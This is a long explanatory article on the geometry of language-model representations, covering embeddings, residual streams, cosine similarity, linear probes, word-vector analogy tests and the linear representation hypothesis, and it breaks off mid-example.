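# Concepts as directions and related concepts as neighbours in the vector spaces of language models

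## How does a language model turn words into vectors?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. It converts each piece of text into a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers, and then works only with these vectors, multiplying, adding and reshaping them. Two numbers can specify a point on a sheet of paper, and three can specify a point in a room. A list of 4,096 numbers specifies a point in a space that nobody can picture, but the same formulas for distance and angle still apply.

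Researchers have claimed that many concepts correspond to approximately straight directions in this space, and that related concepts lie near one another. If the first claim is right, moving along a certain line through the space means moving north, for example, or from false to true. Both claims are older than today's models, but they drew new attention when *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) reported that a simple linear formula recovers the latitude and longitude of places from the internal vectors of Llama-2, a family of language models that Meta released that year.

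### From a place name to a prediction

Before a language model receives any text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. For Llama-2-7b, the list has about 32,000 entries. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports that the name "Calgary" is split into "Cal", "g" and "ary", none of which has anything to do with Canada. The cuts can be quite arbitrary. For example, "Hawaii" becomes two tokens with a capital letter and four without.

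The model then looks up each token's row in the embedding table. Each row holds 4,096 numbers, so the whole table holds about 131 million, all learned in training. The row for "ary" is the same whatever comes before it.

The three vectors now pass through 32 layers, and each layer makes two additions to each vector. The attention block brings in information from the vectors at earlier positions, in proportions that it computes afresh for every text. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, puts each resulting number through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, layer *l* does this to the vector *x*:

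x_mid = x_(l−1) + Attention(x_(l−1) here and at earlier positions)

x_l = x_mid + FeedForward(x_mid)

This is the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The plus signs mean that each layer adds to the running vector instead of replacing it. A layer can remove earlier content only by adding the negative of that content. At the end, the vector at "ary" is the original row of the table plus 64 additions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularised the name "residual stream" for this running total. Its value at one token after one layer is an activation. Gaperon, a more recent model described in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), still has an additive stream, with the same 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions.

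Information passes between positions only through attention, and only from earlier tokens to later ones. The vector at "Cal" therefore cannot hold anything specific to Calgary, because the word could still become something else. Feucht and colleagues give the example of "Space Needle", where the model cannot link "Space" to Seattle before it reaches "Needle", since the next word could have been "Jam". Researchers studying how a model represents a place therefore usually take the activation at the last token of its name, as Gurnee and Tegmark did.

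After the last layer, the model produces a prediction in a step called unembedding. It uses a second set of vectors, again one for each token in the vocabulary. It multiplies the final activation by each of these vectors, entry by entry, and adds up the products, which gives 32,000 scores, one for each token. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, if there were only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

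### Three kinds of embedding space

The word "embedding" causes a good deal of confusion, because it can refer to any of three sets of vectors.

Static word embeddings are the oldest kind of word vector. Programs such as word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014) learn one fixed vector for each word from the words that appear near it. "Bank" therefore has the same vector whether the text is about rivers or money.

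A language model also has fixed vectors, but they belong to tokens, and there are two sets, one for input and one for output. The output set does not just undo the input set. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers, in which the current token's input vector goes straight to the unembedding step. Such a model can at best reproduce how often one token follows another. The input vector for "Barack" must then score highly against the output vector for "Obama", but it need not score highly against the output vector for "Barack".

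Activations, by contrast, change with context. The activation at "bank" after "she rowed to the" differs from the one after "she borrowed from the", although both start as the same row of the table.

Papers use "embedding space" to mean different things. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) uses it for the result of multiplying an activation from any layer by the embedding matrix. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) uses "token embedding space" for where the unembedding step leads, while *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) describes the residual stream itself as a path through "token embedding space". The overlap is understandable, since all the layers add to one stream and the vectors all have the same number of entries. But Elhage and colleagues object to calling activations "the embedding", because the activation at one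 token often carries information about other tokens. They also found that in large models the token vectors mostly occupy a small fraction of the available dimensions, which leaves the rest free for whatever the layers add. Researchers therefore need to test whether a finding about word2vec also holds for the activations of Llama-2.

### Length, distance and angle

The individual entries of an activation mean little on their own. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour. The rotation would change every entry but preserve lengths, distances and angles, which are what researchers measure.

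Length, distance and cosine similarity can all be computed from the dot product, which is also used in the unembedding step. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so for (3, 4) and (6, 8) it is 3×6 + 4×8 = 50. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, so (3, 4) has length √(9 + 16) = 5. The distance between two vectors is the length of their difference. Their cosine similarity is their dot product divided by both lengths, which for (3, 4) and (6, 8) is 50/(5×10) = 1. It depends only on the angle between the vectors, and is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

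| Vector | Length | Dot product with (3, 4) | Distance from (3, 4) | Cosine with (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 10 | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| (4, 3) | 5 | 24 | 1.41 | 0.96 |
| (4, −3) | 5 | 0 | 7.07 | 0 |

The nearest neighbour of (3, 4) is (4, 3) by distance but (6, 8) by cosine. The choice of measure matters in real models too. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) reports that in GPT-2 and LLaMa-7B, activations at the first position of a text are far longer than the others. Their length alone would put them far from the others by distance. Cosine ignores length, which is often desirable, but it also discards any information that length might encode.

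Interpreting a cosine also requires a baseline, which is the typical cosine between two random vectors. Two arrows drawn at random on paper often point in roughly similar directions, but in thousands of dimensions this practically never happens. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, give a short argument for this. If both vectors are scaled to length 1 and the space is rotated until one of them points straight up, the cosine is the vertical entry of the other vector. That vector has *d* entries whose squares add up to 1, and because its direction is random, each square has the same average, 1/*d*. The typical cosine is therefore about 1/√*d*, which is 0.71 in two dimensions and 1/64, or about 0.016, in 4,096 dimensions. A cosine of 0.016 corresponds to an angle of roughly 89 degrees.

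The spread around zero is narrow as well. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) calculates that about 99.7% of random pairs have cosines within three times the typical value, or between −0.047 and 0.047 in 4,096 dimensions. Fewer than one random pair in a billion would reach a cosine of even 0.1.

*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) makes explicit that the result holds only for vectors that centre on zero. Suppose that every activation in a model were the sum of one shared vector of length 1 and a random vector of length 1. Any two activations would then have a cosine of about 0.5, although they have only the shared vector in common. A high cosine between "Oslo" and "Bergen" is therefore poor evidence that the model treats them as related, unless one has first subtracted the average activation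 or at least compared the cosine with that between "Oslo" and an unrelated word such as "teaspoon".

### Reading a number out of a vector

To test whether activations encode a property, such as latitude, researchers fit a linear probe. This is a formula that multiplies each entry of an activation by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. The weights form a vector, and the sum is the dot product of that vector with the activation. The probe's prediction therefore depends only on how far the activation lies along the vector's direction.

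Here are seven invented places whose "activations" have only two entries. We fit the probe to the first four places (the training data), then use it to predict the latitudes of the last three (the test data), which we didn't use in the fitting.

| Place | Activation | True latitude | Prediction, λ = 0 | Prediction, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (training) | (1, 1) | 62 | 60 | 55 |
| B (training) | (1, −1) | 48 | 50 | 47 |
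| C (training) | (−1, 1) | 18 | 20 | 23 |
| D (training) | (−1, −1) | 12 | 10 | 15 |
| E (test) | (1, 0) | 50 | 55 | 51 |
| F (test) | (0, −1) | 35 | 30 | 31 |
| G (test) | (−1, 0) | 20 | 15 | 19 |

The two columns of predictions come from ridge regression, the method that Gurnee and Tegmark used. It chooses the weights W by

Ŵ = argmin ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

where A has one row per place and holds the activations, Y holds the true values, and I is the identity matrix. The first term is the sum of the squared errors. The second is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. In the example the average training latitude, 35, serves as the constant, and Y holds each latitude's difference from it. AᵀA then has 4 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and AᵀY is (80, 20). With no penalty the weights are 80/4 = 20 and 20/4 = 5. With λ = 1 they shrink to 80/5 = 16 and 20/5 = 4,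 so the prediction for place E is 35 + 16×1 + 4×0 = 51.

The usual mark for a probe is R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and one that always guesses the average of the places in question has an R² of 0. The average is a fair baseline because, as Bandeira and colleagues prove, no other constant guess has a smaller expected squared error. A probe that does worse than this baseline has a negative R².

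The probe without a penalty scores 0.99 on the training places but 0.83 on the test places, while the ridge probe scores 0.95 and 0.96. This example is contrived, but real probes have the same problem. A probe with enough freedom fits chance patterns in its training data, which statisticians call overfitting, and a probe on Llama-2-7b has 4,096 weights per coordinate. With fewer places than weights, an unpenalised probe can generally match any set of latitudes exactly, even randomly shuffled ones, which makes its training R² worthless. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore report R² on test data. They choose λ by cross-validation, which means holding back each part of the training data in turn and keeping the value that best predicts the held-back parts.

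A high R² on test data shows only that the information is present and that a linear formula can extract it. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that it does not imply that the model uses the information. Similarly, you can tell a British car's age from its number plate, but the engine doesn't use the plate. A probe's score also doesn't explain why training produced this arrangement.

### Directions without neighbours, and neighbours without directions

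The claim that concepts are directions is separate from the claim that related concepts are neighbours, though both can be true of the same space. On an ordinary map, for example, latitude is a straight direction and related places are close together, but it is easy to draw a map where only one of these is true.

A concept can have a direction in a space without related items being neighbours. If we plot cities on graph paper with latitude running across, at one centimetre for every ten degrees, and the first letter of the name running upwards, at one centimetre per letter, we can read every latitude perfectly with a ruler along the bottom edge. The first claim, the linear representation hypothesis in its simplest form, requires only this. Yet Oslo and Helsinki, which are at almost the same latitude, are seven centimetres apart, and Oslo is much closer to Osaka.

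Related concepts can be neighbours without concepts being directions. Imagine a page on which each country's cities are grouped tightly together, but the groups are placed at random. Oslo is beside Bergen and Osaka is beside Kyoto, so related cities are neighbours. But with a couple of hundred groups, no direction on the page will order them by latitude.

That last failure depends on the page having only two dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, there are so many directions that a probe can nearly always find one that places each country's clump of cities at that country's latitude. The probe would then score well on test cities from those same countries, even if the model represented only which country each city is in and not its latitude. Gurnee and Tegmark raise this possible objection to their own result.

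## What did early word vectors show about nearness and direction?

Researchers first tested both claims on static word embeddings. Most of the results below date from 2013 to 2017 and come from small models. A typical one had 300 numbers per word, compared with 4,096 per token in Llama-2-7b. The results are evidence only about those early models, though some objections to the results also apply to newer work.

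### Counting the company a word keeps

These vectors are based on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. *From Frequency to Meaning* (Turney and Pantel, 2010) traces it to several writers of the 1950s, including the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth. A reader who doesn't know the word "oolong" but reads that people brew, pour and sip it can guess that it is something like tea.

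A computer can apply the same idea by counting how often each word in a corpus, a large body of text, occurs near each of the other words. "Near" usually means in the same sentence or within a certain distance (*Linguistic Matrix Theory*, 2017). The row of counts for a word is its vector. Here are invented counts for four words and three contexts.

| Word | Near "drink" | Near "engine" | Near "the" | Total |
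|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 18 | 2 | 80 | 100 |
| coffee | 32 | 8 | 160 | 200 |
| petrol | 8 | 32 | 160 | 200 |
| diesel | 2 | 18 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 60 | 60 | 480 | 600 |

Raw counts make poor vectors. The cosine between "coffee" and "tea" is 0.999, but "coffee" and "petrol" score almost as high, at 0.98, because counts of "the" make up most of every row. *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) describes this as a main problem with some early count-based methods, in which words such as "the" and "and" strongly affect the similarity of two words but convey little about how their meanings are related.

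A common remedy is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares each count with what chance would produce:

PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ p(w, c) / (p(w) × p(c)) ]

Here p(w, c) is the share of all counts that falls in the cell for word w and context c, while p(w) and p(c) are the shares of the whole row and the whole column. "Tea" has 100 of the 600 counts and "drink" has 60, so if the two had nothing to do with each other, their cell should hold about 100 × 60/600 = 10. It holds 18, which is 1.8 times as many, and the base-2 logarithm of 1.8 is 0.85. The same sum for every cell gives:

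| Word | "drink" | "engine" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.85 | −2.32 | 0 |
| coffee | 0.68 | −1.32 | 0 |
| petrol | −1.32 | 0.68 | 0 |
| diesel | −2.32 | 0.85 | 0 |

The column for "the" is now zero because "the" occurs near all four words exactly as often as expected by chance. The cosine between "coffee" and "tea" is 0.99, while the cosine between "coffee" and "petrol" has dropped to −0.81. "Coffee" is twice as common as "tea" in this corpus, but that makes little difference. The two words have similar rows because they share neighbours, and the table doesn't record whether they ever occur near each other.

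Real tables contain many zeros, which have no logarithm, so researchers often use positive PMI, which replaces every negative or undefined value with 0. Real vectors behave much like the invented ones. *Compositional Operators in Distributional Semantics* (2014) takes word vectors with 2,000 entries each from the British National Corpus, reduces them to two dimensions and plots them. In the plot, "cat" lies close to "puppy" and away from "bank".

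### Three ways to compress the table

Pennington and colleagues mostly used a vocabulary of 400,000 words, which gives a table with 160 billion cells. They estimated that 75–95% of the cells in such tables are zero. Methods for making word embeddings therefore compress the table to a few hundred numbers per word.

Latent semantic analysis (1990) is the oldest of the well-known methods. The columns of its table are documents instead of neighbouring words. It applies singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which the table's rows vary most. Each word's positions along the first few hundred directions form a short vector, and words with similar rows get similar vectors.

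Word2vec, which *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) introduced, never builds the table. It slides a window along the text and adjusts the vectors so that they predict which words occur together. In the version called skip-gram, each word predicts its neighbours, and the probability that word j occurs near word i is

Q_ij = exp(w_i · w̃_j) / Σ_k exp(w_i · w̃_k)

where w_i is the vector of word i, w̃_j is a second vector that word j has for its role as a neighbour, and the dot is the dot product. This is the same softmax that a language model uses in its last step. Word2vec may look like a different kind of method, but Pennington and colleagues point out that if one adds up skip-gram's errors over the whole corpus and groups identical pairs, the total is −Σ X_ij log Q_ij, where X_ij is the number of times that j occurs near i. The text enters this formula only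 through the counts. (In practice, word2vec uses a cheaper approximation to Q.)

GloVe counts first and then fits vectors to the logarithms of the counts:

w_i · w̃_j + b_i + b̃_j ≈ log X_ij

The b terms are single numbers that account for how common each word is. Counts of rare pairs are noisy, so the fit weights a pair that occurs fewer than 100 times by (X_ij/100)^¾. A pair that occurs once has about 3% of the weight of one that occurs 100 times or more.

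Pennington and colleagues derived this formula by considering how words differ. In their corpus of 6 billion tokens, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely near "ice" as near "steam", while "gas" is about 12 times as likely near "steam" as near "ice". For "water", which is related to both, and "fashion", which is related to neither, the ice-to-steam ratios are 1.36 and 0.96. Ratios far from 1 therefore identify words that distinguish ice from steam. Pennington and colleagues designed GloVe so that the difference between the vectors for "ice" and "steam", multiplied by the vector for "solid", gives the logarithm of the ratio for "solid".

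### How well does nearness match human judgement?

An early test used 80 synonym questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL). Each question gives a word and four options, and the program picks the option whose vector is closest to the word's vector. *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports a score of 64.4% for latent semantic analysis. Turney and Pantel give the human average as 64.5% and cite a vector-based system from 2003 that scored 92.5%. The human average is a modest standard because the test-takers are learners of English, although it was apparently high enough for admission to many American universities.

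Other tests ask people to rate pairs of words on a scale. Researchers then rank the pairs by human rating and by cosine, and compute Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. Pennington and colleagues used five sets of rated pairs. On WordSim-353, the most popular, GloVe's correlation was 0.66 with 6 billion tokens of training text and 0.76 with 42 billion. On a set of rare words, it was only 0.48 even with 42 billion.

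The choice of compression method seems to have mattered less than how the counts were prepared. With the 6-billion-token corpus, singular value decomposition of the raw counts scored 0.35 on WordSim-353. When Pennington and colleagues first added 1 to each count, to avoid zeros, and took the logarithm, the same method scored 0.66, level with GloVe and slightly above skip-gram's 0.63.

Some models scored higher than the average agreement between two human raters, but this comparison favours the models. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014), in *SimLex-999*, cite a model with a correlation of 0.71 on WordSim-353, where agreement between two raters averages only 0.61. The model is compared with the average of all the raters, which is less erratic than any one of them. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that it might be fairer to compare a single rater with that average too.

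Hill and colleagues' main complaint is that WordSim-353 doesn't measure similarity. Its instructions asked for a "similarity score" but defined the top of the scale as "very closely related", and the raters gave "coffee" and "cup" 6.8 out of 10, more than they gave "car" and "train". Coffee and cups have almost nothing in common except that people often use them together. Hill and colleagues call this association, and reserve "similarity" for things with shared properties. A car is similar to a bike, since both have wheels and carry people, but only associated with petrol.

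They therefore had 500 paid native speakers rate a new set of pairs, SimLex-999, for similarity alone. Every model they tested captured association better than similarity, and all scored well below the level of human agreement. This is unsurprising given the distributional hypothesis. "Coffee" and "cup" turn up in the same sentences, so they share many neighbouring words, and a program that only counts those words has little to tell them apart by. Hill and colleagues found no evidence that a narrower window favours similarity, as many researchers had believed. Models whose input included the grammatical relations between words did somewhat better.

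Counting neighbouring words tends to put opposites close together, because opposites share many contexts. "Hot" and "cold" differ in only one respect, and both describe water, weather, food and baths. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, make the same point about "man" and "woman", which combine with many of the same verbs because both sit, sleep and drink. The instructions for WordSim-353 told raters to treat antonyms as similar, so the test could not show this closeness to be an error.

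So the claim that related concepts are neighbours holds for static embeddings if "related" is meant loosely. A word's neighbours are words that people use in the same sort of text, which can include synonyms, opposites and things that merely go together. Cosine similarity is also symmetric, a limit that more training text would not remove. Rogers and colleagues note that people do not always find *a* as similar to *b* as *b* is to *a*.

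### King, man, woman, queen

The famous evidence that concepts correspond to directions comes from *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013), which reported that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result very close to the vector for "queen".

Suppose each word's vector has two entries, with "man" at (1, 1), "woman" at (1, 3), "king" at (5, 2) and "queen" at (5, 4). The difference from "man" to "woman", called the offset, is (0, 2), and the offset from "king" to "queen" is the same. The four points are therefore the corners of a parallelogram, and king − man + woman = (5 − 1 + 1, 2 − 1 + 3) = (5, 4), which is "queen". If the same offset also links "uncle" to "aunt" and "actor" to "actress", the space has a direction for gender. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) note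 in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* that cognitive scientists had proposed parallelograms as a model of analogy long before word vectors.

The vectors behind this result came from a recurrent neural network, although people often associate the result with word2vec. A recurrent network is an early kind of language model that reads one word at a time and updates a running summary of the sentence. Mikolov and colleagues built nothing about grammar or meaning into the network's design, trained it on 320 million words of broadcast news, and took the vectors from its input table.

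Their main test had 8,000 questions about grammar, such as "good is to better as rough is to what?", and covered comparatives, plurals, possessives and verb forms. To answer "*a* is to *b* as *c* is to what?", the program computes b − a + c and returns the word with the highest cosine to the result. Only an exact match counts, so guessing from the vocabulary of 82,000 words would score a small fraction of a percent. With the best vectors, which had 1,600 entries, the program answered 39.6% of the questions correctly. It got 62.2% of the verb questions right, 29.2% of the noun questions and 23.9% of the adjective questions. The best score with latent semantic analysis was 16.5%.

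The test of meaning used an existing set of 69 finely divided relations. The program had to judge how well a pair such as dish:bowl exemplifies the relation in clothing:shirt. The rank correlation with the reference ranking was 0.275, which is not strong but beat the previous best system's 0.230. The king and queen example was much tidier than the typical result.

Scores on analogy tests rose quickly. The word2vec paper introduced a larger test, usually called the Google analogy test, with 19,544 questions in 14 categories. About half of the questions are on grammar and the rest on facts such as capitals and currencies. GloVe, trained on 42 billion tokens of text, answered 75.0% of its questions correctly.

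### A broader test

Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, suspected that the Google test was too easy. Two of its five semantic categories, both about countries and capitals, contain 57% of the semantic questions. They built the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), with 99,200 questions spread evenly over 40 relations, and trained a new GloVe model on about 5 billion words. Their model scored 80.4% on the Google test, better than the original GloVe. It scored 28.5% on BATS, even though BATS accepts several answers when more than one is right.

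They give exact scores by relation for a second model, which applies singular value decomposition to a PMI table. It averaged 22.1%, and its highest and lowest scores were on broadly the same relations as GloVe's.

| Relation | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and country | Athens : Greece | 77% |
| Regular plural | student : students | 71% |
| Binary opposites | up : down | 33% |
| Male and female | actor : actress | 25% |
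| Exact synonyms | sofa : couch | 16% |
| Whole and part | car : engine | 3% |
| Animal and shelter | fox : den | 0% |

For the relation in the famous example, the vectors give the right answer one time in four. Some of the low scores may be due to the questions rather than the vectors. Rogers and colleagues suggest that people asked for a lion's equivalent of a trout's river might reasonably answer "den", "savanna", "cage" or "zoo". Rare words also make some categories harder. But neither problem explains the low scores on synonyms such as "sofa" and "couch", and Gladkova and colleagues say they do not know why synonyms fare so badly here when word vectors do well on similarity tests.

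### How much of the score is nearness?

In the Google test, the program discards the question's own words when it searches for the answer, a rule the word2vec paper mentions only in a parenthesis. For king − man + woman, the program therefore cannot answer "king", "man" or "woman".

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed this rule for a set of word2vec vectors. The nearest word was then the one the offset started from ("king", in our example) in 93% of cases and the second word of the question ("woman") in another 5%, so the right answer was nearest in at most 2%. As Linzen concedes, a person would not answer "king" either, so the rule is sensible for solving analogies, but it is a problem when the aim is to show that the space contains parallelograms.

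A small change to the earlier example shows why. Suppose "man" is at (1, 1), "woman" at (1, 1.4), "king" at (5, 2) and "queen" at (6, 3.6). King − man + woman is now (5, 2.4), and the nearest word is "king". Because "king" is excluded, the program answers "queen", which is marked correct. Yet the step from "king" to "queen" is (1, 1.6), nearly five times as long as the step from "man" to "woman" and in a different direction. The four words don't form a parallelogram, and the program succeeds only because "queen" is the nearest word to "king".

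To see how often this happens, Linzen tried methods that use only part of the question. One returns the nearest neighbour of the third word without using the first two. For plurals, it was right 70% of the time, presumably because the nearest neighbour of "banana" is often "bananas". Even moving in the opposite direction to the offset gave the right plural 45% of the time.

Linzen also reversed the questions. The offset from state to city is the offset from city to state with its sign changed, so if one is consistent, the other must be equally consistent. But accuracy fell from 69% to 17% on American cities and states, perhaps because a state has many cities. It also fell from 90% to 53% on well-known capitals, where that explanation doesn't apply because each country has only one. Across the categories, changes in the offset method's accuracy correlated strongly (0.72) with changes in the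 nearest-neighbour method's accuracy.

Rogers and colleagues also found, with both GloVe and word2vec vectors, that accuracy on BATS falls as the distance between the third word and the answer grows. Accuracy was 59% for inflections such as follow:follows, which stay close to the original word, but 8% for derived words such as same:sameness, which take a different place in the sentence and so appear among different words.

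They also looked at whether the offsets for one relation are the same, using verbs with the prefix "re-". If they were, adding the offset from any pair to "marry" would give "remarry". Of the ten pairs in their table, only apply:reapply worked. Acquire:reacquire gave "fiancée", tell:retell gave "betrothed", engage:reengage gave "eloped", and the other six gave "marries" or "marrying". In many of these cases "remarry" was only slightly further from the resulting point than the nearest word, so the offsets may be roughly alike, but they are not constant. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) also points to a lack of parallelism between offsets, and objects to explanations of analogy that require offsets to be parallel.

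The rule against answering with a word from the question also lowers the method's score. Given "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", the program cannot return the correct answer, "white". This affects questions about colours, languages and animal shelters, so part of the low BATS score comes from the way the test works.

### What survives

The offset contributes something. Linzen compared the full method with the nearest-neighbour method and with one that leaves out the first word ("woman" plus "king", without subtracting "man"). He used three sets of word2vec vectors, which differ in how many words on each side count as neighbours in training. The scores below for the two partial methods come from subtracting the margins he reports.

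| Words on each side | Third word only | Second and third words | Full offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 12% | 53% |
| 5 | 24% | 31% | 60% |
| 10 | 25% | 32% | 58% |

Without computing an offset, it is possible to get more than half of the analogy score for the vectors with the ten-word window, but less than half for those with the two-word window. The two-word vectors have the lowest overall score but the best evidence for consistent offsets, so ranking models by analogy score can fail to rank them by how consistent their offsets are.

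Word vectors can contain information about a relation even when the score on BATS is low. Rogers and colleagues tested a method called LRCos, which learns from many pairs at once. Given pairs such as brother:sister and husband:wife, it fits a logistic regression, a linear classifier like the probes in the previous section, to separate words like "sister" and "wife" from other words. It then looks for a word that is close to "king" and belongs to the female class. LRCos was much more accurate than the offset method and did just as well without the rule about question words, though it still did better when the answer was nearby. It also needs the answers to form a coherent class, which rules out synonyms. For example, "couch" and "automobile" are each a synonym of another word, but that doesn't put them in a common class.

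This suggests that static embeddings have a usable direction for some concepts, but that the difference between two words' vectors is a poor way to find it. The words "man" and "woman" differ in more than gender, and the difference between their vectors includes all of those other differences too. Fitting a direction to dozens of pairs averages out much of this unrelated variation.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) say that the king and queen result probably helped make the idea of linear representations prominent. They also cite GloVe's drop on BATS as a warning that finding such representations depends on the model, the test and the concept.

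Early word vectors are also limited by having only one vector per spelling. Rogers and colleagues observe that the difference between "king" and "queen" could not exactly match the one between "man" and "woman", if only because Queen is also a band. Activations can represent the monarch and the band differently, so the same test on activations may give a different result.

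## What does it mean to say that a concept is a direction?

The linear representation hypothesis, as usually worded, is that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. This wording comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Lee and colleagues searched Google Scholar for the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" and found only five papers up to the end of 2022, the earliest a 1976 cognitive science paper about an imaginary number line. By December 2025 the total was 612. The phrase doesn't mean the same thing in all of these papers, and some versions of the hypothesis can be true of a model while others are false.

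### What the usual wording leaves open

One version is about what activations consist of. In the notation of Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, an activation h is a sum:

h = b + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each W is the vector for one feature, and each x is the strength of that feature in the text. The activation for Oslo might be b plus 3 times a vector for "city" plus 2 times a vector for "northern". Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, call this a "bag of features" and suspect that this description is incomplete, because most computer programs use far more intricate data structures than bags. A bag that contains "dog", "man" and "bite", for example, doesn't record who bit whom.

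Another version requires that a linear formula can recover each x from h. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call the sum "linear representation" and this recovery "linear accessibility", and show that accessibility is the more demanding requirement. Suppose three features have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and only one of them is ever present at a time. The direction of the activation shows which one is present. But no linear formula can detect only the third feature. To give 0 for the first two, the formula needs a weight of 0 on both entries, so it also gives 0 for the third.

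The usual wording also doesn't specify how many features are directions. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguished a weak version of the claim, that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong version, that all or the vast majority are. Smith considered the weak version well supported and the strong one much more speculative, since finding many directions is not strong evidence that a network uses nothing else. When some readers seemed unconvinced even of the weak version, Smith explained that he had meant something like "researchers can often find fairly uncontroversial examples".

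Neither version implies that people can understand the features. Smith points out that a network could work entirely with directions that mean nothing to us, or with understandable features in a more complicated format. A linear feature also doesn't have to be one-dimensional. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that a feature may occupy a plane instead of a line.

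### Word pairs, probes and steering vectors

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, identify three senses in which researchers call a concept linear:

- **Subspace:** the differences between paired words, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", all lie along one line. This is the claim from the word2vec era.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the concept from an activation. Gurnee and Tegmark's result is of this kind.
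- **Intervention:** adding a certain vector to an activation changes the concept in the model's output and leaves other concepts alone. This is steering.

It isn't obvious that a concept that is linear in one sense must be linear in the others. Park and colleagues prove that the senses are connected in the last step of a language model, where the model turns its final activation into probabilities. If λ(x) is the final activation for text x, and γ(y) is the unembedding vector of token y, then

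P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y))

where λᵀγ is the dot product and ∝ means "proportional to". The sum that the softmax divides by is the same for every token, so it cancels when we compare two tokens:

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)ᵀ(γ(queen) − γ(king))

If γ(queen) − γ(king) points the same way as γ(woman) − γ(man) and the difference for every other such pair, then a single direction, γ_gender, gives the log ratio for all of the pairs, up to a scaling factor for each pair. The subspace sense therefore leads to the measurement sense. Park and colleagues suggest that this direction has one advantage over a fitted probe. If French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for gender might partly measure whether the text is French, but a direction taken from word pairs would not.

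For the intervention sense we need a vector to add to λ(x), and it must leave other concepts alone. Park and colleagues restrict this requirement to concepts that can vary independently of gender, which they call causally separable. The choice between English and French qualifies, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. (English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable from each other, since they can't vary freely.) The steering vector λ_gender must then satisfy

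λ_genderᵀγ_gender > 0 and λ_genderᵀγ_Z = 0

for every concept Z that is separable from gender. The first condition means that adding the vector raises "queen" relative to "king", and the second means that it leaves the choice between "king" and "roi" as it was. In principle, one could find such a vector by comparing the activations for "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". In practice, it is hard to find pairs of texts that differ in only one concept.

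### Why a model's predictions don't fix its angles

In general, γ_gender and λ_gender are different vectors, because a model's predictions do not determine the angles between its vectors.

Take any invertible matrix A, meaning one whose effect another matrix, A⁻¹, can undo. Replace every unembedding vector γ with Aγ, and every final activation λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ. Each token's score is then

((A⁻¹)ᵀλ)ᵀ(Aγ) = λᵀA⁻¹Aγ = λᵀγ

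which is the score it had before. All the probabilities therefore stay the same, for every text. (We could also add one fixed vector to all the unembedding vectors. This would change every token's score by the same amount, which the softmax ignores.) But unless A only rotates, reflects or uniformly rescales the space, it changes some of the angles.

An invented model has four words and two dimensions. Its final activation for the text "Long live the" is (−1, −2). The matrix A adds the second entry of each unembedding vector to the first, so it turns (0, 1) into (1, 1). The matching change to the activations subtracts the first entry from the second, so (−1, −2) becomes (−1, −1).

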